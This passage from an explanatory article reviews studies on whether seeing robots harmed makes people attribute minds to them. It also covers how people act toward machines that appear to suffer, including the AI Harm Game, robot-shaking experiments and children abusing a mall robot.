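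The survey asked only about mental capacities, so it can't show whether people think that cooperation or a human-like body earns moral consideration. Before the conjoint experiment, though, Ladak and colleagues asked a separate group to rate 24 features. This group ranked cooperation first and moral judgment second, so people do say that good behaviour matters when asked. They were less accurate about other features, ranking language fourth and recognising emotions eighth, even though recognising emotions had a clearly larger effect than language on people's choices in the experiment.

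Dreksler and colleagues also asked whether society should protect the welfare of various groups for their own sake. The table shows the percentage who agreed.

| Group | US public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| AI without subjective experience | 22% | 12% |
| AI with subjective experience | 43% | 46% |
| Animals | 91% | 91% |

Subjective experience made a larger difference here than sentience did in the Corion experiments. On the full scale, the average answers differed by about half a standard deviation for the public and a whole one for the AI researchers. This supports the idea that the Corion experiments understate the effect of experience by asking about AIs in general. But participants saw both kinds of AI in the same list, which made the intended difference obvious, and some may have answered differently about the two because they thought they should.

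Even so, only about half as many people would protect an AI with subjective experience as would protect animals. Some may have been unable to imagine such an AI, and others may have imagined one that can see and hear but not suffer, which the definition allows. Others may believe that it could suffer but care less about it because it isn't alive. To find out, researchers could describe an AI and an animal with the same capacity for pain, and ask how wrong it would be to hurt each of them.

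## Whether seeing a machine harmed makes people attribute a mind to it

Telling adults that an AI can feel makes them a little more concerned about AIs. Moral concern could also lead people to believe that a machine can feel. A person who sees someone stab a robot might first sense that this is wrong, and only then conclude that the robot must have suffered.

The dyadic theory predicts that seeing a machine harmed will make people attribute a mind to it. According to the theory, people recognise wrongs by matching them to a template with a wrongdoer and a victim, so when an act seems wrong but has no obvious victim, they tend to complete the template by perceiving someone who suffers. Proponents call this dyadic completion.

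Dyadic completion should have the most effect when it is unclear whether the victim has a mind. Gray, Young and Waytz (2012) point out that nobody can observe another mind directly, and that neither brain activity nor self-reports settle whether one exists. Their examples of ambiguous cases include a fetus, a patient in a vegetative state and the computer Watson. Few people doubt that a colleague can feel pain, but they may be more open to suggestion about a robot.

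### A patient, a robot and a corpse

Ward, Olsen and Wegner (2013) tested the idea in five studies, described in PsyPost's *People attribute minds to robots and corpses that are targets of harm* (2013). Participants read a story in which someone either deliberately harmed the victim or did nothing wrong and then rated the victim's mind.

| Victim | Harmful version | Neutral version | Mind attributed after harm |
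|---|---|---|---|
| Patient in a vegetative state | A nurse unplugs the patient's food supply | The nurse does her job satisfactorily | More |
| George, a social robot | His caretaker stabs him with a scalpel | The caretaker oils his circuits | More |
| Corpse | A mortician violates the body | The body comes to no harm | More |
| Sharon, a fully conscious woman | Her boss physically abuses her | Her boss behaves normally | Less |

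Participants who read the harmful versions rated the patient, the robot and the corpse as more capable of feeling pain. They also attributed more of other capacities to them, such as hunger, self-control and planning. Dyadic completion doesn't require all of this, because a victim can suffer without being able to plan. Ward and colleagues found that the higher ratings for pain statistically explained the higher ratings for the other capacities, as if participants first decided that the victim could feel pain and then inferred the rest. The smallest effect they reported was *d* = 0.38.

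*Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally* (Wieringa, Müller and colleagues, 2024) found that accidental harm did not have the same effect. This fits dyadic completion, because the template requires an intentional wrongdoer. It is also evidence against the simpler idea that any mention of damage makes people think of pain.

But the harmful version of George's story may have given participants evidence that he can feel. In it, the caretaker, Dr. Richardson, stabs George's sensors, while in the neutral version he oils George's circuits. A robot with sensors sounds more capable of feeling than one with circuits. Participants may also have reasonably inferred from Dr. Richardson's behaviour that George feels pain, since a caretaker presumably knows what George can feel and people don't usually torment things that feel nothing. This reasoning would lead them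 to rate George's pain higher after a deliberate attack but not after an accident, even if they weren't filling a gap in a moral template.

### Why Sharon lost some of her mind

Participants who read that Sharon's boss abused her thought she was less able to feel pain and had less of a mind overall. Ward and colleagues connected this with earlier research on dehumanization, the denial of human qualities to others. They suggested that abuse makes people dehumanize victims who clearly have minds, but attribute some mind to victims with little or none.

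The rating scales could have contributed to this contrast. Most people would rate an ordinary woman near the top of a scale for feeling pain and a robot near the bottom, so Sharon's ratings had little room to rise and George's had little room to fall. If a disturbing story just made participants less sure of their answers, their ratings would move towards the middle, lowering Sharon's and raising George's. But uncertainty should have raised all of George's low ratings, and apparently not all of them rose when other researchers repeated the study.

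### Stabbing George again

Wieringa and colleagues ran two close replications of the robot study, with 429 and 677 adults. They preregistered both in 2020, so the results reflect how people saw robots before ChatGPT.

The original George had "surprising emotional capabilities", such as detecting and showing happiness and fear. The researchers suspected that this had made the effect of harm larger than it would be for most robots, so they had half of their participants read about a George with no emotional abilities.

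The second experiment also changed Dr. Richardson's motive. In the original story, he stabs George out of envy of George's creator, so the creator could be the real victim. In the new version, Richardson is the creator. He is bored with the work of keeping George running, and he knows that he is harming George. This makes George more clearly the victim, but it also gives participants more reason to believe that George can be hurt.

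The table shows average agreement, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), that George can feel pain and that he has 18 other mental capacities.

| Version of George | Treatment | Pain, Experiment 1 | Pain, Experiment 2 | Other capacities, Experiment 1 | Other capacities, Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional abilities | Kind | 2.61 | 2.14 | 3.82 | 3.58 |
| Emotional abilities | Stabbed | 2.95 | 2.73 | 3.76 | 3.39 |
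| No emotional abilities | Kind | 1.84 | 1.34 | 2.51 | 2.00 |
| No emotional abilities | Stabbed | 2.09 | 1.57 | 2.51 | 2.17 |

Participants were again slightly more willing to think George could feel pain when he was stabbed, but they still mostly disagreed that he could. Converted to *d*, the effects were about 0.24 and 0.29. Describing him as having emotional abilities had a much larger effect, with *d* of about 0.6 and 0.8. There was no good evidence that harm affected ratings of pain more when George had these abilities.

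Unlike in 2013, harm did not raise ratings of the rest of George's mind. Wieringa and colleagues report that harm had two opposing effects. It led participants to think George could feel more pain, and participants who thought so also attributed more of a mind to him. This should have raised the ratings by 0.13 points in the first experiment and 0.20 in the second. But among participants who gave the same answer about pain, those who read about the stabbing rated the rest of his mind about 0.2 points lower. The researchers suggest that participants may have denied George a mind to justify the harm, or to cope with the eeriness of a robot that reacts to emotions.

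A less dramatic explanation is that harm raised only the pain ratings. Suppose that reading about the stabbing raises a participant's answer about pain from 1 to 2 and changes nothing else. Her pain rating will then match that of a participant who read the kind version and always thought that George feels a little, but she will rate the rest of his mind lower. The calculation would show a negative effect of harm even though nobody denied George anything. The averages fit this explanation well, because harm changed the pain ratings and left the others roughly the same.

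Participants judged the stabbing to be wrong, with averages of 2.33 and 2.72 on a scale from 1 (extremely wrong) to 7 (extremely right). Since they mostly denied that George could feel pain, many must have had other reasons for condemning it. Emotional abilities made George seem clearly more sensitive to pain but did not reliably make stabbing him seem worse. In both experiments, participants rated the stabbing worse on average when George had emotional abilities, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance, so there may be a small effect.

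The story also changed participants' opinion of Dr. Richardson far more than their opinion of George, which changed only slightly. When Dr. Richardson stabbed the robot, participants thought he was much less likely to help others or empathize with them (*d* of about 1.5 and 1.1, respectively).

### Wounded faces, tasers and flowers

*Avatars in Pain* (Swiderska and Küster, 2018) used pictures, which can show a wound without describing anyone's motives. Participants saw computer-generated robotic and humanlike avatars with or without a facial wound. The wounded avatars seemed to participants to have more of a mind.

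This result doesn't show whether the damage or the wrongful act caused the effect. Küster and Swiderska (2020), in *Seeing the mind of robots*, varied the two separately. Each of 253 participants saw one picture of a robotic or human avatar, with or without a burn on its face. In the picture, a hand either pointed a taser at the avatar or offered it a flower.

The burn raised ratings of the avatars' capacity for pain (*d* of about 0.4) and of their experience and consciousness (about 0.3). Whether the hand held a taser or a flower made no significant difference to these ratings, although participants judged the taser much more wrong. If sensing a wrong leads people to perceive a mind, the taser should have had some effect.

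Defenders of dyadic completion can reply that the template also covers good deeds. A flower implies someone who enjoys it, just as a taser implies someone who is hurt, so both pictures might have led participants to perceive a mind. Küster and Swiderska accept that their results are compatible with this explanation. A third set of pictures, with no hand, would have helped to test it.

The averages also suggest that the burn raised the robot's mind ratings less than the overall result implies. On a 7-point scale, they rose by only 0.28 points with the taser and 0.16 with the flower, compared with 1.32 for the human avatar with the flower. The robot's pain ratings rose more, by about half a point in both cases. The difference between the two kinds of avatar was not statistically significant, but the robot's results resemble George's in that harm affected ratings of pain more than ratings of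 the rest of the mind.

People attributed no less mind to the human avatars when they had a burn, although they attributed less to Sharon after her boss abused her. Perhaps a computer-generated face with a blank expression leaves more room for doubt about whether it has a mind than a woman with a job and a boss does. Or the result for Sharon may depend on the details of her story.

People can also infer from a burn what a robot is made of. Küster and Swiderska gave both kinds of avatar the same skin texture, and a robot whose skin burns may seem more like an animal than one whose casing dents. If so, participants changed their view of the robot because they had new evidence about its body.

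### Helping a robot, and being attacked by one

If dyadic completion also works for good deeds, helping a robot should make it seem capable of pleasure. Tanibe, Hashimoto and Karasawa (2017) tested this in *We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it* with 129 participants in Japan, who read about a relative's broken housework robot. In one version somebody repaired the robot, and in the other somebody moved it to the next room. Some participants imagined doing this themselves, while others imagined watching their relative do it.

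Participants who imagined repairing HK-12 themselves thought it was more capable of pleasure than those who imagined moving it. Participants who imagined watching showed no such difference. The effect doesn't seem to come from the robot working again, because onlookers should then have shown it too. The onlookers' result is also a problem for dyadic completion, since they too imagined a good deed with an agent and a recipient. Those who imagined doing the repair may have wanted to believe that the robot appreciated it.

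Dyadic theorists expect people to see a wrongdoer as especially capable of planning and acting, which can be tested with robots that do harm. In *Robots as Malevolent Moral Agents* (Swiderska and Küster, 2020), 125 participants read about a caregiver robot that either attacked an old man who had tripped or failed to support him. They attributed less agency to the robot that attacked him. In a second experiment, which used pictures, participants rated the robot's capacity for experience at an average of 3.39 out of 7 when it reached out to help the man, 2.67 when it attacked him with a club, and 2.42 when it did nothing.

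These ratings suggest that moral reactions can affect how much of a mind people see in a robot, but not in the way that dyadic completion predicts. People may attribute more of a mind to a robot victim because they like it and sympathize with it, whether or not they are looking for a victim to complete a template.

### How the order of questions can create a link

Many of the studies of children and adults found that people who attributed more feeling to a machine also objected more to mistreating it. If thinking the mistreatment is wrong can lead people to attribute more feeling to the machine, this link could exist even if nobody judges harm by what the victim can feel.

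Suppose four adults hear that Matt pushed a robot named Drew. Ana and Ben think the push was very wrong because robots are expensive. Carla and Dev don't mind much. None of the four has ever thought that robots can feel fear. The interviewer asks how wrong the push was, and then how afraid Drew can feel, both on a scale from 0 to 3. Since Ana and Ben have just condemned the push, "a little" now seems to them like a fitting answer to the second question.

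| Participant | How wrong the push was | Drew's fear, asked before the story | Drew's fear, asked after the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Ben | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Carla | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dev | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The answers in the last column correlate perfectly with the verdicts, even though none of the four people considered Drew's feelings when judging the push. If the interviewer had asked about fear before telling the story, the two would not have correlated.

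Ana may silently condemn the push as soon as she hears about it, so her judgment could affect her answer about Drew's fear even if a researcher asks about fear between the story and the verdict. Asking about fear first can also affect the verdict, because a person who has just said that Drew gets frightened may feel obliged to object when someone pushes him over. A researcher can reduce both problems by asking about the robot's mind on one day and about the push on another.

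The experiments with George suggest that this effect is small. Stabbing him instead of treating him kindly moved ratings of right and wrong by 2.8 points in the first experiment and 2.4 in the second, but moved pain ratings by only about 0.3 and 0.4. If judging the act wrong caused the whole change in pain ratings, each extra point of wrongness raised them by 0.1 to 0.2 points. Among people who all read the same story, an effect that size would produce a correlation of only about 0.1 between the two ratings. The 2021 analysis of children's judgments about Drew found a correlation of 0.52 between experience and verdicts. The comparison is loose, because those children were judging a boy and a toy bear as well as a robot, and children may be more easily swayed than adults. But the effect of verdicts on perceived experience seems too weak to explain most of the link between them.

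### Telling the two directions apart

Researchers can test whether attributed experience affects moral judgment by randomly assigning what participants learn about a machine's feelings, as in the experiments with Corion. It is harder to test whether moral judgment affects attributed experience, because researchers must vary how wrong an act is without revealing anything about the victim. A scenario in which someone sticks a scalpel into a machine's sensors fails to do this because it also gives participants information about the machine.

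One solution would be to keep the physical act the same in both versions of the story, with a stranger who knows nothing about robots cutting open George's arm. In one version the stranger has permission and is looking for a loose wire, and in the other he does it for fun. George's body and the damage to it are the same, and the stranger's choice is no evidence of what George can feel. If participants still attribute more pain to George when the stranger cuts him for fun, the wrong itself must be affecting their view of him.

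A researcher could also tell half of the participants in each group that George can feel pain and the other half that he can't, then ask everyone how wrong the cut was. The same experiment would then test both whether seeing George harmed makes people attribute a mind to him and whether believing he can feel pain makes them judge the harm more severely.

### A loop between harm and wrongness

The influence can run in both directions at once. A person might object to a kick because she thinks the robot felt it, and then become more certain that it did because she objects. Proponents of the dyadic theory call this a dyadic loop and believe it helps explain how opinions harden.

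Experiments with children have found that beliefs about harm and beliefs about wrongness can influence each other. When experimenters told 7-year-olds that an arbitrary act, such as covering one's head with sticks, was harmful, the children judged it immoral, and still did three months later. When experimenters said only that such acts were wrong, the children came to associate them with harm.

The evidence for machines comes mostly from separate experiments. Describing Corion as sentient raised moral concern, and describing an attack on George raised ratings of his pain. Tanibe and colleagues come closest to showing both steps in the same people. Participants who imagined repairing HK-12 also thought it deserved more moral rights, and its apparent capacity for pleasure statistically explained the difference. But the researchers randomly assigned only the repair, not the belief about pleasure,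 so the link between that belief and moral rights is only a correlation. Imagining the repair also made participants more reluctant to throw HK-12 away, but no more reluctant to hit it with a bat. A stronger belief in its feelings should have made them more reluctant to do either. People who have just fixed a machine also have an obvious reason not to throw it out, whether or not they think it has feelings.

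Even if both effects are real, they are probably too small for the loop to amplify a person's initial reaction much in a single sitting. If each extra point of wrongness adds 0.1 to 0.2 points of attributed pain, as with George, and each extra point of attributed experience adds about a quarter of a point of wrongness, as in the children's judgments of Drew, the reaction would grow by only about 3 to 5%, however many times the loop repeated. A video of robot abuse that people discuss for weeks might have a larger effect, but those people would also be hearing one another's opinions.

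## How people act when a machine appears to suffer

The adults who judged Drew, Corion and George never had to give up anything for a machine, unlike the children who could share their tokens with a robot. Someone who thinks chatbots can't suffer may still hesitate to torment one, and someone who thinks hurting robots is wrong may do it anyway to save time. Some researchers have therefore let people hurt a machine that seems to suffer and recorded what they did.

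### Five cents to hurt a chatbot

Carter Allen, Joshua Lewis and Lucius Caviola devised the AI Harm Game, in which people can earn a little extra money by hurting a chatbot. In *Moral Concern for AI*, 498 people in the United States played it with OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o. Caviola explained the procedure in *A Future with Digital Minds?*, an episode of PRISM's podcast about machine consciousness.

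Participants first chatted with the AI so that they knew it was intelligent. The researchers had set it up to claim throughout that it was conscious and could suffer. They told participants that harming the AI would give it negative feedback and make it simulate suffering, and that, according to experts, nobody could rule out real suffering. As a precaution, they also instructed the model not to experience true suffering, without telling participants.

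Participants chose between two buttons three times. The first button harmed the AI and earned the participant an extra five cents, and the AI replied that this really hurt and begged the participant to stop. The second spared the AI and earned nothing extra, and the AI thanked the participant. Participants could therefore earn up to 15 cents extra by harming the AI every time. They also rated how capable the AI was of suffering at the beginning and end of the study.

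On average, participants harmed the AI in 1.4 of the three rounds, and so gave up about eight cents each. Most people may have harmed it once or twice, or nearly half may have harmed it every time and the rest never. But participants became less willing to harm it in later rounds, so at least some must have changed their minds.

Most participants rated the AI's capacity for suffering at or near zero, both before and after the game. Their ratings rose very slightly, which fits the earlier evidence that seeing a machine harmed makes people attribute a little more feeling to it.

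Women and older people were more reluctant to harm the AI, while people who scored higher on selfishness and psychopathy were more willing. Selfish people presumably care more about the money, so we would expect that result whatever made the others hold back. The psychopathy result is slight evidence that empathy or guilt held people back, because people high in psychopathy tend to feel less of both. But they may also care less about what researchers think of them.

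*Reluctance to Harm AI*, by Allen, Lewis and Caviola, reports an earlier version of the study, in which 394 people recruited through Prolific played with ChatGPT-4. Most of them also remained sceptical that AIs can suffer. On average they harmed the AI in 1.8 of the three rounds, which is more than half. They were reluctant only in comparison with someone who takes the money every time, as we might expect of a person who thinks the AI feels nothing. The two versions used different models and participants, so the drop from 1.8 to 1.4 is not good evidence that people are becoming kinder to AI.

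Other research by Caviola suggests that this scepticism is hard to shift. Caviola and Ali Ladak asked over 1,000 Americans to imagine meeting Emma, a friendly colleague in the year 2100 who turns out to be an AI. Participants rated whether different beings have real feelings on a scale from 0 to 100. They gave ChatGPT roughly 10, an ant roughly 45 and a human close to 100, and they rated Emma only slightly above ChatGPT. Other participants read that they had been close to Emma for a year and that all experts agreed she was conscious, but they still rated her below the ant. Will Millership, one of the podcast's hosts, suspected that people who really had such a bond would find it much harder to shut Emma down than to squash an ant. Caviola agreed that people's views could change quickly. The participants in the AI Harm Game had known the AI only briefly, and many already treated it better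 than their ratings would suggest.

### A robot that cries when someone shakes it

Marieke Wieringa, who led the two repeats of the experiment with George, also studied how people treat a robot they can touch. Radboud University's *Can you feel sorry for a robot?* describes these tests, part of Wieringa's 2024 doctoral thesis. Some participants watched videos of people treating robots well or badly. Others had to shake a robot violently. Sometimes the robot did nothing, and sometimes it responded as if it were in pain. It could make pitiful sounds, and according to Popular Science's *Researchers tortured robots to test the limits of human empathy*, its eyes could grow larger to show sadness.

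Participants felt guiltier when the robot responded as if it were in pain, and were less willing to shake it again. When it showed no emotion, they seemed to have no difficulty shaking it. In another test, participants could do less of a boring task by shaking the robot for longer. Most were happy to shake a silent robot, but chose the boring task once the robot began to make pitiful sounds.

The university doesn't explain how Wieringa measured guilt, and it gives no sample sizes or averages. We know the direction of the effects but not their size, so we can't tell how much boredom people would put up with to spare the robot. heise online's *Can humans feel compassion for robots?* noted that the thesis was unpublished at the time.

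The silent robot makes the result easier to interpret, because participants who worried about breaking an expensive machine or looking violent in front of a researcher should have hesitated to shake it too. But the pitiful sounds may have stopped some people because the noise was unpleasant, and others because they thought something inside the robot had come loose. Wieringa could check this with a third robot that makes an equally unpleasant alarm or rattling sound when shaken.

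The sounds may also have reminded participants of a rule against violence. Most agreed that robots should respond realistically to mistreatment, because this signals that violence is not okay. A person who thinks this way might stop when a robot cries, even if they don't believe it is in pain. Others may have begun to wonder whether the robot was in pain, since Wieringa says such displays can make people slightly more inclined to believe that it is.

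People may react to a machine's cries before they have considered whether it can feel. In a study described in Scientific American's *Human Hearts Bleed for Abused Robots*, 40 volunteers watched videos of a robot dinosaur that purred when treated kindly and made crying and choking noises when abused. They became physically agitated during the abuse and reported negative feelings afterwards. In a second experiment, 14 people in a brain scanner watched similar videos of a robot and a human. Their brains responded similarly to affection towards either, but abuse of the human caused more concern. IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System* mentions children who held a Furby, a furry talking toy, upside down while it loudly objected. They said they knew it was only a toy but worried that they were hurting it.

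People don't always stop when a machine protests. *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* describes a study by Bartneck and colleagues that repeated one of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments with a robot as the victim. In Milgram's experiments, participants thought they were giving a man electric shocks for his mistakes, and the experimenter urged them on when they wanted to stop. The robot shook its arms and complained that the shocks were hurting it, but every participant continued to the maximum of 450 volts.

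As Caviola pointed out, nobody gave orders in the AI Harm Game. Bartneck's participants may have felt sorry for the robot and continued because the experimenter told them to. Their obedience shows only that any sympathy they felt wasn't strong enough to make them disobey.

### Why people spare a machine they think can't feel

Allen, Lewis and Caviola suspected that participants in the AI Harm Game might simply dislike reading a plea for mercy. They therefore ran a separate condition with the same buttons, payments and kinds of reply, but told participants that the AI had written its replies before the study began. Pressing a button would only determine which text appeared on the screen. The table shows what four possible explanations predict for the two versions.

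| Why participants might spare the AI | AI replies live | AI wrote the replies earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Pleas for mercy are unpleasant to read | Some restraint | Some restraint |
| Five cents isn't worth having | Some restraint | Some restraint |
| The AI might really suffer | Some restraint | No restraint |
| It is cruel to hurt someone who responds | Some restraint | No restraint |
| **What participants did** | **Spared it in about half of the rounds** | **Were willing to harm it** |

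The first two explanations can't account for the difference. The pleas were equally unpleasant in both versions, and participants who thought the AI had written them earlier did want the five cents. The result also counts against the simplest kind of reflexive empathy, in which words of distress alone make people hold back. A reflex may still have played a part in Wieringa's experiments, because a trembling robot that cries in a person's hands may affect people more than text on a screen.

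Caviola takes the result to mean that people have to feel that there is "someone" there, whether or not they think it is conscious. Participants were much more likely to feel that they had interacted with someone when the AI replied live. An experiment mentioned by Wieringa and colleagues also fits this interpretation. People hesitated more before hitting a bug-shaped robot with a hammer if they had read a story about its preferences and experiences. The story could have made the robot seem like someone even though it did not ask for mercy.

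But in the condition with the earlier replies, participants had no one to interact with and no reason to worry that pressing the button might cause suffering. The condition therefore can't show whether the interaction or the worry made the other participants hold back.

Even a slight suspicion that the AI can suffer could explain much of the restraint, and the researchers had just told participants that experts couldn't rule it out. Suppose a participant thinks there is a 2% chance that the AI suffers when she presses the button. If she would pay more than $2.50 to prevent the suffering when she was certain of it, she should give up five cents to avoid the risk. She could do this and still rate the AI's capacity for suffering at almost zero without contradicting herself.

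Calum Chace, the podcast's other host, suggested that participants might change their minds about the AI when they had to decide whether to hurt it. Their ratings at the end were still close to zero, so any change was either very small or had passed by the time they filled in the questionnaire.

The reasons participants gave point to self-image. According to Caviola, they usually said that they didn't think the AI could really suffer, but that it would still be wrong to harm it, or that they didn't want to be the type of person who does that. Like the children's reasons for protecting Alexa, these explanations are weaker evidence because people gave them after making their choice. They are still plausible, since readers thought much worse of Dr. Richardson for stabbing a robot that most of them believed felt no pain, and people may judge themselves by the same standard. Wieringa and colleagues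 connect such judgments with Kant's argument that a person who is cruel to animals is also hardened towards other people.

Participants in the AI Harm Game may have acted kindly partly to make a good impression, as people often do when they know they are in an experiment. They played online with no experimenter beside them, but they knew that researchers would see their choices. Researchers could also see the choices of participants who thought the AI had written its replies earlier, so being watched can't alone explain the difference between the groups. But tormenting an AI that answers live looks much worse than choosing an unpleasant reply it has already written, so the wish to look good could still have contributed. To test this, researchers would have to let people make choices that nobody could trace to them.

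The small payment can't explain why participants treated the two versions differently, but it limits what we can conclude about how much they cared. When Allen, Lewis and Caviola offered more money, participants were more willing to harm the AI. We would expect this with nearly any motive for sparing it, including doubt, kindness and concern for appearances. Without knowing how quickly people gave in as the payment rose, we can't tell whether most of them objected firmly or felt only a slight unease, for which they would give up no more than a few cents.

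Curiosity probably made participants seem less kind than they were. Someone who had never heard an AI beg for mercy might press the button once to see what would happen, then stop. This could explain part of the decline over the three rounds, but so could guilt after reading the first reply. Participants who spared the AI in the first round could help distinguish the two explanations. Curiosity should have led some of them to try the other button later, while guilt over a previous choice would not.

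### Children who hit a robot in a shopping mall

About ten years before the AI Harm Game, researchers in Osaka sent a remote-controlled humanoid robot called Robovie 2 around a shopping mall. According to IEEE Spectrum, groups of unsupervised children repeatedly punched, kicked and shook it. They also insulted it and blocked its way. Nearly all the children in the closet experiment had hugged a robot from the same family.

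In one study, researchers spent 13 days interviewing 23 children aged 5 to 9 who had seriously abused a robot, including physically. Most said they were curious about how it would react or enjoyed abusing it, and most also considered it humanlike. Children have also said they mistreated robots because of pressure from friends.

Business Insider's *Japanese researchers watch as a gang of children beats up their robot* reported that half of the children thought their actions were "stressful or painful" for the robot. The researchers later concluded, more cautiously, that about half believed the robot could perceive the abuse. A machine can detect a kick without suffering, so some of the children may have thought only that the robot noticed them.

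Even if half of them, about a dozen children, did think they were hurting the robot, we couldn't tell from the interviews whether believing a robot can feel makes children gentler, because the children who hadn't abused it weren't interviewed. Say 100 children meet the robot, and 80 think it can feel while 20 think it can't. If ten children in each group hit it, half of the children who hit it think it can feel. But only one in eight of those who think it can feel hit it, compared with one in two of the others. So the belief could make children much less likely to hit the robot and still be common among those who do.

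The interview may also have influenced the children's answers. A child who has just kicked a robot may tell an adult that it suffered because that seems the right thing to admit, or deny it to avoid trouble. Asking children whether the robot can feel pain before they meet it would solve this problem, and would also show whether those who say yes leave it alone.

Curiosity explains the abuse here better than it explains the choices in the AI Harm Game. A robot that responds to a kick gives a curious child a reason to kick it again, particularly if each kick produces something new. Adults may react similarly. In a field study reported in *Too good to be true* (2024), a small Nao robot had cookies to give to passers-by. Twenty-one people stole cookies from it, and nine touched it uninvited. Eight of those nine repeatedly pressed its power button. Nao told them not to touch it, or not to take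 a cookie without permission. Two people quickly walked away, but most of the others were amused and touched it more, until the experimenters had to stop them. Nobody mistreated the person who took the robot's place in other parts of the study.

Wieringa's participants stopped shaking a robot that cried, while Nao's complaints mostly encouraged people to continue. This may be because "Do not touch me" expresses an objection rather than pain, and touching a power button seems unlikely to hurt. The passers-by who met Nao also hadn't agreed to take part in an experiment, so they may have felt less pressure to behave well. The observers identified 18 of the 21 cookie thieves as male and thought men were more inclined than women to mistreat Nao. But we can't tell whether men were more likely to steal without knowing how many men and women walked past.

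In the project that led to *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots*, researchers in Osaka expected adults to stop children from attacking the robot, so they programmed it to tell children from adults by their height. Business Insider reports that the robot fled towards adults if it met somebody shorter than 4 feet 6 inches and there weren't enough taller people around. A child who behaves in front of an adult may just expect to be told off, and may not have changed his mind about what a robot feels.

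Being watched could therefore explain some of the contrast between the mall and the laboratory. But the two settings differed in many other ways, including the children's ages. The children who hugged Robovie in the laboratory had already got to know it on their own, whereas those in the mall came across it in passing and often had friends with them. No study has yet compared how the same children treat the same robot with and without an adult nearby.

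### What each mismatch means for the experience account

The experience account concerns what people judge to be wrong, and people often do things they think are wrong. Kicking a robot that supposedly feels pain therefore counts less against the account than sparing a chatbot that supposedly feels nothing. A boy who kicks a robot and believes it feels pain may also believe he is being naughty, just as he may when he hits his sister. The interviews in the mall covered why children abused the robot and whether they thought it suffered, so they don't show whether the children thought the abuse was okay.

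The AI Harm Game is more of a problem for the account because many participants apparently did make a moral judgment. They said harming the AI was wrong and that it couldn't really suffer. If they meant both, they condemned an act that they didn't think made anyone suffer. The account can explain this only if they were less sure that the AI couldn't suffer than they admitted, or if they thought harming it would make them more likely to hurt people.

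In both settings, the choice had little consequence for the person making it. Acting on slight unease cost an adult five cents, and a child could act on slight curiosity without consequence as long as no adult was looking. Neither choice requires a strong conviction about machines. The same person might even laugh at a robot's complaints in a crowd and spare a chatbot at home on the same day, without changing her mind about whether either can feel.

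To test how much people's beliefs about an AI's suffering affect their behavior, researchers could have everyone play the AI Harm Game with an AI that replies live, but tell some participants that experts are certain it can't suffer and others that experts think it probably can. They would also have to ask participants whether they believed this, since even a story about unanimous experts did little to convince people that Emma had feelings. If participants who were sure that the AI felt nothing still gave up the money as often as the others, uncertainty about whether it could suffer could not explain their choice.
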